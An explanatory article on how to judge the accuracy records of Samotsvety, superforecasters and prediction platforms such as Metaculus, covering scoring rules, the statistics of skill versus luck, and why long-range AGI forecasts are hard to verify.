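# The track records of Samotsvety, other superforecasters and prediction platforms on long-range technology questions

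## Forecasting teams, superforecasters and prediction platforms

Judgmental forecasting means using human judgement and the available evidence to estimate the probability of a future event, then checking that estimate against what happened. Since 2011, several teams and websites have done this for thousands of questions about elections, wars, epidemics and technology, and a few have built long public records of accuracy. Some of these groups also forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as people across most mental work. Their records are the main reason people give those forecasts special weight.

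About 1,900 people on the website Metaculus have given dates in answer to *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, and their combined estimate in late 2026 was April 2030. Samotsvety (2022), a small forecasting team with an excellent competition record, gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving within twenty years, which puts its even-odds date after 2042. The two forecasts were made four years apart and use different definitions of AGI, so part of the gap is not disagreement. Readers still have to decide how much weight to give a team's competition record or a crowd's size.

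The tournaments behind Samotsvety's record mostly dealt with events less than a year away, so they are weaker evidence of the team's skill on long-range questions. Citing that record, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that if tournaments exist to find out whom to trust, "the science has spoken", and Samotsvety quotes him on its home page.

### Questions, resolutions and horizons

A forecasting question specifies an event, a deadline and resolution criteria, which are the rules for deciding whether the event happened. That decision is called the resolution. The horizon is the time between a forecast and its resolution, and nobody can score the forecast until it resolves.

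*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives a typical short example from a contest that began in September 2011. Forecasters estimated the probability that Silvio Berlusconi, then prime minister of Italy, would resign, lose a vote or otherwise leave office before 1 January 2012, and could change their estimates as often as they liked. Berlusconi resigned in November 2011, so even those who had answered on the first day had their result within three months.

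Even short questions need detailed rules. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open sets deadlines in Pacific Time and closes a question as of the day the event happened, regardless of when the press reported it. If an agency later revises an economic figure, the first published figure still counts. The site treats plain errors differently. When a United Nations food agency overstated some data for Pakistan a thousandfold, the site's staff wrote to the agency and got the number corrected. If an outcome remains in dispute, the site may void the question.

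The AGI question on Metaculus opened in August 2020, and Metaculus lists its closing date as 24 December 2199, though few participants expect to wait that long. At one point the middle half of the crowd's probability lay between 2026 and 2038. Because the question resolves when the event occurs, each forecaster submits a probability distribution over dates instead of a single percentage. According to the criteria in Manifold's question of the same name, a single software system must, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour conversation by text, image and audio with judges who are trying to catch it out. A system might be able to pass for some time before anyone ran the test. People who answered in 2020 still don't know, six years later, how good their forecasts were.

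In 2022 Good Judgment Open ran a set of questions on climate change. According to the announcement, *Forecasting climate change and the long-term future*, they included the probability that climate change would cause human extinction by 2100 and by 2300. Nobody would be left to score the forecasts if extinction occurred, and no participant will live to see the 2300 question resolve.

### The groups and how they arose

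The word "superforecaster" comes from a competition that the US intelligence community paid for. From 2011 to 2015, its research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), had five university-based teams forecast hundreds of political, economic and military events. According to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government account of the contest, there were about 100 questions a year, and every team sent its forecasts daily to an independent evaluator. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, run by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It was also the only team that IARPA kept on, according to Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of 'Superforecasters'*.

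In the first two years, questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 days at most. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* explains that IARPA wanted short deadlines so that it could check the forecasts. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that IARPA also picked questions on which a reasonable forecast would fall between 10% and 90%. This excluded most of the unlikely possibilities that are common in discussions of distant technology.

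Mellers and Tetlock's group identified its superforecasters through an experiment that began with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, recruited through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. It randomly assigned them to conditions that differed in whether they received training in probability and whether they worked alone, in teams or on a market. After a year it took the five most accurate people from each condition, 60 in all and roughly the top 2%, and put them into five teams of twelve. Volunteers who had worked alone without training therefore competed only against others who had done the same. The project repeated the selection each year, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* presents this as the project's winning strategy.

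If the first year's leaders had only been lucky, they would have fallen back towards the average in the second year, but Mellers and colleagues found no sign of that. Some did fall back over the whole tournament, though according to Kokotajlo about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. All 60 joined elite teams and no comparable group continued as before, so it is unclear how much of their later accuracy came from their own ability and how much from working with other top forecasters.

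After the tournament the project became a business, Good Judgment Inc, which registered "Superforecaster" as a trademark in 2016 (TrademarkDir, *SUPERFORECASTER*). The company sells forecasts and training. It also runs Good Judgment Open, a website where anyone can forecast, argue in the comments and compete in themed "challenges". It offers some of the site's best users the title of Superforecaster, for "elite accuracy, along with quality comments and collegiality". A superforecaster today may therefore have competed in the IARPA tournament or joined years later through the website.

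In early 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, founded Foretell, a public site for forecasting questions on technology and security policy. CSET described its aim as connecting forecasts of near-term events to the larger questions that policymakers care about. More than 2,000 people had taken part by January 2022, when the site passed to a University of Maryland laboratory and was renamed INFER (Russell, 2022, *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*). US government policymakers were to define its questions from then on. RAND, the American policy research organisation, took over in 2024 and relaunched the site as the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RAND, 2024). The site has since closed, but RAND keeps a read-only archive of seven seasons, with the final rankings and 298 scored questions out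 of 409 published.

Samotsvety began on Foretell, where Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland forecast as a team and placed first in the team rankings for 2020 and 2021. They then invited others, mostly people who had stood out on Good Judgment Open for their accuracy and sensible comments, along with a few from INFER and Metaculus. Some strong forecasters joined through friends. Lifland, who wrote up the group's 2022 AI forecasts, acknowledged that this tilted the group towards effective altruism, a movement that has long given money and attention to the risks of AI. He therefore published a second figure for the five participants who had not been closely involved in the movement before they joined. Those five gave a 26% chance of AGI within twenty years, compared with 32% for all eleven participants.

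Samotsvety lists sixteen members, including a doctor turned biosecurity researcher, a philosopher and several students, but the number who contribute varies by forecast. Eight people contributed to its estimate of nuclear risk in March 2022. In October 2024, seven gave probabilities for catastrophes over the next ten years. The post reporting those probabilities (Sempere, 2024) was still the group's latest in May 2026.

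Much of the activity has moved elsewhere. Sempere now heads forecasting at Sentinel, which monitors global catastrophic risks and draws its forecasters from Samotsvety's best. Tolga Bilge researches AI policy at the campaign group ControlAI, and Vidur Kapur forecasts for Sentinel, Good Judgment and a hedge fund, among others, according to Reletter, a newsletter directory. Sentinel's weekly questions are mostly short-term. In April 2026, for example, *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* (Sempere, 2026) published the team's odds on the Democrats taking the US Senate that November. Sentinel says judgmental forecasting is "best suited to" the timescales it works on, which suggests some caution about the forecasts that some of the same people make for 2100.

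Metaculus is much larger, and anyone can open an account and forecast. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, the astronomer Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright founded it in 2015, and it is now a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to stated public aims. The site combines users' forecasts into what it calls the community prediction. By its own count, Metaculus has collected about three million predictions on 21,138 questions, of which 9,201 have resolved. It also hires out a smaller group of Pro Forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes how Metaculus compares them and the community with AI programs that forecast on the same site. "Metaculus thinks" can therefore refer to different groups of forecasters, although in discussions of AGI it nearly always means the open crowd.

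On Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi, the probabilities come from trading. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and nothing when it does not, a price of $0.60 implies a 60% chance (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023, *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*). Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi risk real money, whereas Manifold uses play money. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus AGI question is meant to resolve by the same criteria, but its expected date has been in 2036, compared with 2030 on Metaculus. Part of the difference may be that Manifold's expected date is an average, which a small probability of very late dates can make years later, while Metaculus reports a median.

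The Forecasting Research Institute designs forecasting studies and recruits people to take part in them. In 2022 it held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and subject experts answered long-range questions, including on AGI, and debated their reasoning in teams. The superforecasters had earned that name on shorter-range questions in Good Judgment's tournaments. Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public about AI progress.

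### A selected team and an open crowd

Samotsvety and the superforecaster teams work in much the same way. A few people who have been accurate before discuss a question, share what they have found, and give their forecasts, which somebody then combines. Samotsvety spent several weekly meetings going section by section through a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI threatens humanity's survival. Members short of time skimmed it or watched the talk on it. On Metaculus, a formula combines the forecasts of anyone who chooses to take part. Users can discuss questions there too, but they don't have to read anything before forecasting.

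Lifland thought this difference was decisive for AI. He gave Metaculus's views on the subject little weight, mainly because the site rewarded shallow forecasts on many questions, and he guessed that fewer than a fifth of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. He also objected that the aggregate included anyone who registered. He ranked Samotsvety above the superforecasters too, though he admitted he was biased. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but they concern how forecasters work, and Lifland had no resolved AGI forecasts to check whether the extra reading made anyone more accurate.

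Mellers and colleagues found that volunteers randomly assigned to teams were more accurate in both years of their experiment than those who worked alone. Within teams, members who commented more were also more accurate. Teams did better even though, as the paper notes, discussion can lead members to conform, leave the effort to others, or repeat what everyone already knows. However, the experiment compared individual forecasters and did not test a single team's aggregate against that of a large crowd. A crowd may have an advantage there, because people who work separately make separate mistakes, which tend to cancel when their answers are averaged. The questions also suited discussion, because teammates could share the latest news about events only months away. There is much less news of this kind to share about a date decades away.

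Discussion also makes agreement among forecasters weaker evidence that they are right. Mellers and colleagues report that members of the superforecaster teams shared their findings so widely that their knowledge largely overlapped. Similar forecasts from a dozen of them are therefore closer to one very well-read forecaster's estimate than to a dozen independent estimates.

The same caution applies to comparisons between groups, because they share members. Half of the sixteen people on Samotsvety's list are also superforecasters. One of them, Juan Cambeiro, was an analyst for Metaculus when he last updated his profile in 2023, and another member, Molly Hickman, was a data analyst at the Forecasting Research Institute. Lifland and the philosopher Pablo Stafforini have placed near the top of Metaculus tournaments. A handful of people can hardly change the overall forecast of a crowd of 1,900,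 but they can considerably change that of a panel of a few dozen. When Samotsvety and a group of superforecasters agree, a reader may therefore be counting some of the same opinions twice.

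## How forecasting accuracy is scored, and how many questions it takes

Samotsvety's first-place finishes, the title of superforecaster and Metaculus's public record are all based on scores, and each site calculates its scores differently. A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. A score on a single question is very weak evidence of skill, because unlikely events sometimes happen, and a forecaster who correctly judged one unlikely then gets a bad score. Whether a record shows skill depends on the rule, the questions, when the forecasts are scored and, most of all, the number of questions.

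### Brier scores, log scores and calibration

The most common scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time always gives 0.25.

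Good Judgment Open uses an older version, which adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer, "no" as well as "yes". The same 70% forecast then scores (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18, and the scale runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. The Good Judgment Project also used this version. According to Kokotajlo, its best individual in the second year, Doug Lorch, averaged 0.14, which is equivalent to 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* gives superforecasters 0.086 on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with human forecasters and uses the 0-to-1 version. These two scores don't show which performance was better, because the questions were different.

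The squaring has a purpose. Suppose a site simply paid forecasters the probability they had given to whatever happened, and asked whether a fair die would land on six. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* works this out: someone who gives the true chance, about 17%, averages 0.72, while someone who says 5% averages 0.80. Exaggeration pays. A rule is "proper" if forecasters get their best average score by stating what they believe, and the Brier score passes this test. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, shows that the expected score is

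p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is the unpredictability of the event, which remains in even a perfect forecaster's score. The second is the forecaster's own error, which is zero only when q equals p.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 and all others score below 0, so here higher is better. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it doesn't. Giving 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares this to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and can no longer play. Metaculus avoids this by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%.

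The choice between the two rules matters most for rare events. A forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is 5% loses 0.0016 in expected Brier score, the same as one who says 46% when it is 50%. The log score penalizes the first error about thirteen times as heavily as the second. Metaculus says it prefers log scores because it wants to forecast unlikely events with large consequences. On questions about a date, such as its AGI question, it adds a small constant to the forecaster's probability density at every date, which limits how low a score can fall, and then takes the logarithm of the density at the actual date.

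Calibration is measured across a forecaster's whole record. For example, when a well-calibrated forecaster says about 70%, the event happens about 70% of the time. Calibration is valuable, but a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still nearly useless. If 30 of 100 questions resolve "yes", one forecaster might say 30% every time. Another might say 10% on fifty questions, of which five resolve "yes", and 50% on the other fifty, of which 25 do. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a better Brier score (0.17, against 0.21 for the first) because they could tell the likelier events from the less likely ones.

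Calibration is also hard to check on a short record. If a forecaster has said 70% only twenty times, anything from 10 to 18 "yes" outcomes is compatible with perfect calibration. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) concludes that every common measure has faults and recommends reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration together. It also notes that wrong or ambiguous resolutions can make an otherwise proper scoring rule reward dishonest forecasts.

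### Why raw scores depend on the questions

The questions can affect a Brier score more than the forecaster does, because even a perfect forecaster has an expected score of p(1 − p) on an event with probability p. That is 0.25 for coin flips and 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. MacKay compares a place where it rains on half of all days with one where it rains on one day in ten. Someone who knows only those frequencies scores 0.25 in the first and 0.09 in the second. Rescaling the scores to try to make them comparable also changes the penalty for a given error, and MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different questions.

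Forecasters can exploit this by choosing which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that someone with an average Brier score of 0.16 should skip every question whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly, because they should expect answering to worsen their average. Two equally skilled forecasters who choose different questions can therefore have very different raw scores.

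Relative scores remove much of the effect of question difficulty by comparing forecasters on the same question. Metaculus publishes two scores based on the log score. One of them, the baseline score, compares a forecast with chance, which is 50% on a yes-or-no question. A forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100, while a forecast of 80% scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. The baseline score still depends on difficulty, because everyone can beat chance on easy questions.

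The peer score removes that advantage. It is the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the question, multiplied by 100. If three people give 80%, 60% and 30% to an event that happens, their peer scores are about +63, +20 and −84. Apart from rounding, the scores on any question add up to zero, but the community prediction has a positive peer score on average because a median is more accurate than most of the people who contribute to it. A forecaster with a positive peer score has therefore beaten the typical participant but may still be less accurate than the community prediction.

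### The relative score on Foretell and INFER

The scores behind Samotsvety's team victories come from Foretell and INFER, which ran on software from Cultivate Labs. *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) gives the formula, which the company calls the Accuracy Score. For each day a forecaster has an active forecast, the software takes their Brier score, on the 0-to-2 scale, and subtracts the median Brier score of everyone with an active forecast that day. It then adds up the differences and divides by the number of days the question was open, including any before the forecaster joined. Negative scores are better than the median.

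If a question stays open for 100 days and resolves "yes", a median forecast that stays at 60% scores 0.32 a day. A forecast of 80% scores 0.08 a day, an advantage of 0.24. A forecaster who holds 80% from the first day gets −0.24 for the question, while one who enters it after forty days gets −0.144 because the advantage lasted for only 60% of the time.

INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the leaderboard figure as a cumulative score, and Sempere and Lawsen confirm that Foretell ranked people by the sum of their relative scores, not the average. On Good Judgment Open, which uses the same formula, a skipped question counts as 0. A forecaster who beats the median by 0.02 on each of 100 questions therefore scores −2.0 and ranks above one who beats it by 0.06 on each of 20 questions and scores −1.2, although the second has three times the advantage per question. We can't convert a total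 such as Samotsvety's −3.259 for 2021 into an advantage per question without knowing how many questions the team answered.

Adding up the scores also has benefits. It removes the incentive to skip questions that would spoil a good average, and it rewards people for forecasting what the site's sponsors want to know. Answering many questions isn't enough to win, because copying the median on a yes-or-no question earns about zero. Copying does earn points where the benchmark is the average of other people's scores, as with the peer score, because a combined forecast beats the average forecaster. Metaculus adds up peer scores in its tournaments, and it hides the community prediction at the start of many tournament questions to discourage copying.

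### The moment of scoring

Most sites let people update their forecasts, so one question can produce several different scores. In an example from Metaculus, a question stays open for five days and resolves "yes". A forecaster makes no prediction on the first day, says 40% on the second, 70% on the third and fourth, and 80% on the fifth. The daily baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27. The forecaster would score worse than chance (−32) if only the first forecast counted, but well (+68) if only the forecast at closing counted.

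Metaculus normally averages a forecaster's score over the question's whole life, but it also calculates "spot" scores from the forecasts standing at one chosen moment. A spot score taken at closing can be excellent even if the forecaster learned the answer from the news that week. Good Judgment Open's plain Brier score averages only the days on which a forecaster had a forecast standing, so people who join late, when more is known, have an easier task. In a business example from Schuler and colleagues, predicting next year's sales to within 1% is much harder a year ahead than five days before publication, but both forecasts earn the same ordinary Brier score.

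A time-averaged score on a five-year question covers forecasts at every horizon from five years down to a day, with half the weight on the last two and a half years. Measuring how well someone forecasts five years ahead requires scoring the forecasts they made at the start.

Time-averaging can also make a proper rule improper. On Good Judgment Open and Foretell, a question that resolved early counted only the days up to that point. Sempere and Lawsen consider an event with a 10% chance of happening two weeks after a question opens, and no chance afterwards, on a question due to close after a year. If it happens, those two weeks make up the whole of the question's life. If it doesn't, they make up 2/52 of it, and a high early forecast costs almost nothing. The forecaster gets the best expected score by choosing the x that minimises

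0.1(1 − x)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × x²,

which is about 74%, although the true probability is 10%. Sempere was competing on Foretell for Samotsvety at the time, so he was criticising a rule under which he was winning.

Many questions about technology have this form. They ask whether something will happen before a deadline, so they can resolve early only as "yes". Sempere and Lawsen quote Misha Yagudin, Sempere's teammate, on a Foretell question about whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook under antitrust law by January 2025. He wrote that a "yes" would bring him a lot of points, while a "no" would come years later, when he probably wouldn't care about them. Sempere and Lawsen do not think most forecasters distort their answers deliberately, though they found a Good Judgment Open question on Thailand's prime minister whose early probabilities looked too high in this way. Metaculus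 deals with the problem by scoring every day between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date as 0 and keeping those days in the average.

### Telling skill from luck

Even a proper score on identical questions contains a great deal of luck. Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability p and another is always off by d, saying p + d. Write X for the outcome, 1 or 0. On one question, the second forecaster's Brier score exceeds the first's by

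(p + d − X)² − (p − X)² = d² + 2d(p − X).

Since X averages p, the last term averages zero, and the expected gap is d². The standard deviation, the usual measure of how much a quantity varies around its average, is √(p(1 − p)) for X and therefore 2d√(p(1 − p)) for the gap.

If an event has a true probability of 30%, and one forecaster says 30% while another says 40%, the first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.07 when the event doesn't happen and worse by 0.13 when it does. The first forecaster's expected advantage is 0.01 per question, and the standard deviation is about 0.09, nine times as large. On questions like this, the less accurate forecaster gets the better score 30% of the time.

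Over N independent questions, the standard deviation of the average gap shrinks by a factor of √N. For the expected gap to reach 1.96 standard deviations, the usual threshold for 95% confidence, the number of questions has to be

N = 1.96² × 4p(1 − p)/d² ≈ 3.84 × 4p(1 − p)/d².

For p = 0.3 and d = 0.1 this gives about 323. Even that is generous, because with 323 questions the observed gap still has only an even chance of clearing the threshold. A four-in-five chance takes about 660. The number rises steeply as errors get smaller:

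| True probability | Forecaster's error | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 points | 81 |
| 30% | 10 points | 323 |
| 30% | 5 points | about 1,290 |
| 50% | 10 points | 384 |
| 5% | 2 points | about 1,820 |

MacKay reaches similar results for events with a true probability of 50%. A forecaster who is ten percentage points off has a 16% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so he also gives a rule for comparing two real forecasters. If their probabilities typically differ by ten points, their average scores over 100 questions must differ by more than 0.02 for luck to be an implausible explanation. He applied a version of this rule to his mathematics department's prediction contest for the 2010 World Cup, which he had won by 0.002 over 64 matches, and concluded that he had probably been lucky.

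*Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, by a Metaculus employee, makes the same point by simulation. A perfect forecaster competed with one whose forecasts contained random errors, and even with 100 questions, the chance of a statistically significant difference could be below 50%. One reader objected that this only showed how small the simulated difference in skill was, and that gaps among the top twenty in a recent Metaculus contest were as large as the largest in the simulation. The objection is partly fair, since large differences do show up quickly, as the first row of the table shows. A few dozen questions are enough to separate a careful forecaster from a careless one, but not to rank several careful forecasters.

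### Correlated questions and lucky winners

The formula assumes that questions are independent, and many are not. AI Prophet's *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets* gives the example of two questions on whether Bitcoin will rise above $100,000 and above $100,500. Anyone right about one will almost certainly be right about the other, so together they provide little more information than one question. If every pair of questions has the same correlation r between its score gaps, N questions carry as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred questions carry as much information as about nine independent ones, and adding more questions cannot raise that number above ten. Metaculus gives highly correlated questions less weight in its tournaments for this reason.

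When questions are correlated, one event can decide a good part of a forecasting contest, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine did in a contest on Scott Alexander's blog. Astral Codex Ten (2023) reports that 508 people gave probabilities for 71 events in 2022. The winner, Ryan Kupyn, a forecasting researcher at Amazon, thought that others were underrating the chance of an invasion and that an invasion would also move inflation, share prices and cryptocurrencies. He gave those outcomes higher probabilities than he believed, since last place was no worse than second. He wrote that he would probably have done much worse than the average entrant if Russia had not invaded.

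Alexander described the entries as 508 lottery tickets, and luck does matter more to who wins in a larger field. If luck follows a bell curve, the luckiest of 508 people will typically have luck about three standard deviations above average. Aldous simulated a tournament of 100 questions with 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 points. The winner was most often around the hundredth most accurate contestant, and the most accurate contestants never won. Their forecasts were nearly the same, so their scores were too, while a few of the many contestants with moderate errors happened to err in the right direction on many questions.

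In the same model, one-on-one comparisons were much more reliable: a forecaster with a typical error of 10 points had a 92% chance of beating one with a typical error of 20 points. The paradox also weakened when nobody in the field was close to perfect, which is surely closer to real life. Aldous adds that he treated contestants' errors as independent, whereas real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong together. His result is a much stronger reason to distrust first place in a single large contest than to distrust a record of repeatedly finishing near the top.

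A winner's score combines skill with more than the usual share of luck, and only the skill carries over to the next contest. Winners therefore tend to fall back towards the average, an effect called regression to the mean. How far they fall depends on how much of the spread in scores comes from skill. In the Good Judgment Project, according to Kokotajlo, forecasters' accuracy in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with their accuracy in the next. We should therefore expect someone two standard deviations above average in one year to be about 1.3 standard deviations above it in the next. The drop is large, but the forecaster keeps a real advantage, which is consistent with the finding that most superforecasters kept their status. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, likewise describe forecasting skill as a stable trait that past accuracy helps to identify.

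The 0.65 correlation came from years with about 100 questions each. With only ten questions of the same kind, the standard formula for the reliability of a shortened test gives a correlation of about 0.16. Someone who scored two standard deviations above average on one set of ten could then expect to score only about a third of a standard deviation above average on the next.

### Questions that take years to resolve

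Long-range records have far too few questions to meet these thresholds. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive has 298 scored questions, fewer than the 323 needed to detect a ten-point error even if one person had answered them all and all were unrelated. Hardly any of them can help measure accuracy over long horizons, since sites running on this software seldom asked questions lasting more than two years, according to Sempere and Lawsen.

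The answers to questions about the same decade are also likely to be correlated. AI capabilities, chip sales and electricity demand in 2035 all depend heavily on how fast AI develops, so a forecaster who is wrong about that will be wrong about most of them. Even after they resolve, hundreds of such questions could show little more than whether each forecaster judged that one trend correctly.

Suppose a group has ten resolved long-range questions that are independent, each with a true probability of 30%. By the same formula, only an error of about 57 points, such as forecasting 87% instead of 30%, would be detectable at 95% confidence. A forecaster who was ten points off on every question would still have a 35% chance of outscoring a perfect one. In Sempere and Lawsen's simulations of a tournament with five questions and about thirty competitors, a perfect forecaster finished in the top three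 13.5% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance.

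## What Samotsvety's record consists of

Most of Samotsvety's reputation comes from two seasons on Foretell, the site later renamed INFER. Sempere, Yagudin and Lifland entered as a team and won both. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* gives the team a relative score of −0.912 for 2020 and −3.259 for 2021; negative scores are better than the median forecaster's. The second-best teams scored −0.062 and −0.889. In 2021 the platform also paid about fifty "Pro Forecasters", recruited partly for their results on other sites, who scored −0.267.

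### Two winning seasons

The 2021 season ended that December, but its scores kept changing. In September 2022 Samotsvety was still reporting a smaller lead:

| Season | Samotsvety | Second team | Pro Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −0.912 | −0.062 | not given |
| 2021, as of September 2022 | −2.43 | −1.039 | +0.064 |
| 2021, latest figures | −3.259 | −0.889 | −0.267 |

The likely reason is that some questions resolved late. Lifland's profile on the RAND Forecasting Initiative (formerly INFER) includes 2021-season questions that closed as late as September 2023. One of his best scores, −0.426, came from a question about who would sit on the top committee of China's Communist Party at the end of 2022.

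Scott Alexander praised the team as "around twice as good as the next-best team", which fits the older 2021 figures. The latest ones give a ratio of nearly four, and the 2020 ones nearly fifteen. None of these ratios measures how much more accurate the team was, because a rival who exactly matched the median would score zero and make the ratio infinite.

The other teams also seem to have been weak. Molly Hickman, who was not one of the three, scored −0.529 as an individual in 2020 and −1.624 in 2021. If the platform scored teams and individuals on the same scale, she did far better than the second-best team in both years. Samotsvety does not say how many teams it beat, or how the platform turned three people's forecasts into one score.

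The individual rankings are better evidence. The three finished fifth, sixth and seventh in 2020 and all made the top five in 2021. The RAND Forecasting Initiative says it ranked 152 people in the first season and 397 in the second. Samotsvety's list also puts Lifland first for 2020, which contradicts the other ranks unless late resolutions moved him up. Exact places on this leaderboard mean little. In *Progress Open Thread* (2020), a Foretell forecaster wrote that two questions resolving "no" had just moved him from second place to first.

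The three teammates pooled their research, so counting them as one forecaster is safest. If rankings were random, that forecaster would have about a 1 in 1,700 chance of finishing in the top seven of 152 and then in the top five of 397. The true odds of doing this by luck are less extreme, because people who answer many questions tend to finish far above or far below the median, while casual entrants stay close to it. Even so, luck is a poor explanation for two such results in a row.

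A Vox article excerpted in Samotsvety's *Media mentions* reported that the four most accurate forecasters in INFER's history were all members of the group. The gap between them and fifth place was bigger than the gap between fifth and tenth. The all-time ranking reflects persistence as well as accuracy.

### The questions behind the totals

Lifland's profile, which gives a rough idea of how many questions these totals cover, lists between 21 and 40 scored questions for 2020 and more than 40 for 2021. Most concern events due within three or six months. The 2020 questions on the RAND Forecasting Initiative covered topics such as the number of AI papers posted online in one quarter, the money that facial recognition companies would raise in half a year, and the opening price of GameStop shares on a particular Tuesday.

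A few questions appear to cover longer periods. The antitrust question on which Yagudin had noticed the lopsided incentives was due to run until January 2025, but it closed in September 2023, and Lifland's score on it was only −0.019. Others were about how a figure would change "over the next three years". The RAND Forecasting Initiative scored these in instalments, and Lifland's results for them cover only 2021.

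Lifland's scores on 36 of his questions that closed between January 2022 and September 2023 add up to −2.34, or −0.065 per question, and he beat the median on 25 of them. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to score −0.05 or better. His average is about three standard errors from zero. If the questions were independent, luck would be an unlikely explanation, but they are only partly independent, since four concern the same reshuffle of China's leadership and several track the technology industry over the same six months. Five questions account for about three fifths of his total score.

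His 2020 results are much less conclusive. On the last twenty questions to close that season, he averaged −0.015, which is less than one standard error from zero, so those questions alone could not distinguish him from a median forecaster.

### Results on other sites

Samotsvety gives Good Judgment Open scores for twelve of its sixteen members. It divides each person's Brier score by the corresponding median, so a ratio below 1 is better than the median. The ratios run from 0.63 for Jonathan Mann to 0.82 for a member who uses the name belikewater, and half are below 0.74. The ratios are more informative than the raw scores because the medians differ. Vidur Kapur and Sempere have similar ratios, 0.74 and 0.71, although Kapur's raw score was 0.276 against a median of 0.372 and Sempere's was 0.206 against a median of 0.29.

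These gaps are large by the standards of the previous section. Lifland scored 0.23 on 139 questions, against a median of 0.301. On the 0-to-1 scale, his advantage is about 0.035, well above MacKay's threshold of 0.02 for 100 questions. But the median user of an open website is not hard to outperform, and Lifland says the gap is "a bit inflated" because he sometimes acted on tips from other forecasters and chose questions on which the crowd seemed very wrong.

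The ratios also depend on how diligently people update their forecasts. Sam Glover's rose significantly after he became inactive in late 2021, presumably because his old forecasts stayed the same as new information came in. On a question that closes in three months, someone who follows the news closely can gain a lot by updating.

Several members have won contests on their own. Juan Cambeiro came first in an IARPA tournament on COVID-19 and in Good Judgment Open's challenge on the 2020 US election. Jared Leibowich finished first of 7,000 in Good Judgment Open's "In the News 2021" competition and was first of 3,000 in the next year's competition when Samotsvety last updated his entry. His second strong year is better evidence than his first, because the first was the result that drew attention to him.

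Many members, though, were invited because they had done well on Good Judgment Open. A group that recruits people for their excellent scores will have excellent scores, including some that owe a good deal to luck. If the members' accuracy persists as it did in the Good Judgment Project, they should keep about two thirds of their advantage over the average forecaster, which would still make them a very good team.

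The bet on Russia's invasion of Ukraine is much weaker evidence. It put the group fourth on Insight Prediction, then a new betting market, and Samotsvety says the ranking came from "one (1) large bet". The members deserve credit for risking money on their judgement. But a winning bet does not show how good the probability behind it was, because someone who thinks an event has a 45% chance should buy at 20 cents, and so should someone who is certain of it. Lifland's estimate a few weeks before the invasion was about 45%. He also gained −0.130 on INFER's invasion question, so the same event appears twice in the record.

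### Lifland's review of his own forecasts

The most useful document in the record is Lifland's *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022), because it includes his bad results. He was ninth on Metaculus's overall leaderboard, which he attributed to trying to predict on almost every question for about a year. He found that his forecasts were about as accurate as the community prediction when questions closed, which is respectable but far short of the margin on INFER.

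His yes-or-no forecasts held up well. Nearly everything he gave less than a 5% chance failed to happen, and nearly everything he gave more than 95% did happen. He did worse when he had to spread probability over a range of numbers or dates, as a forecast of when AGI will arrive requires. Too many outcomes landed in the far tails, where he had put very little probability, and he concluded that his tails were too short.

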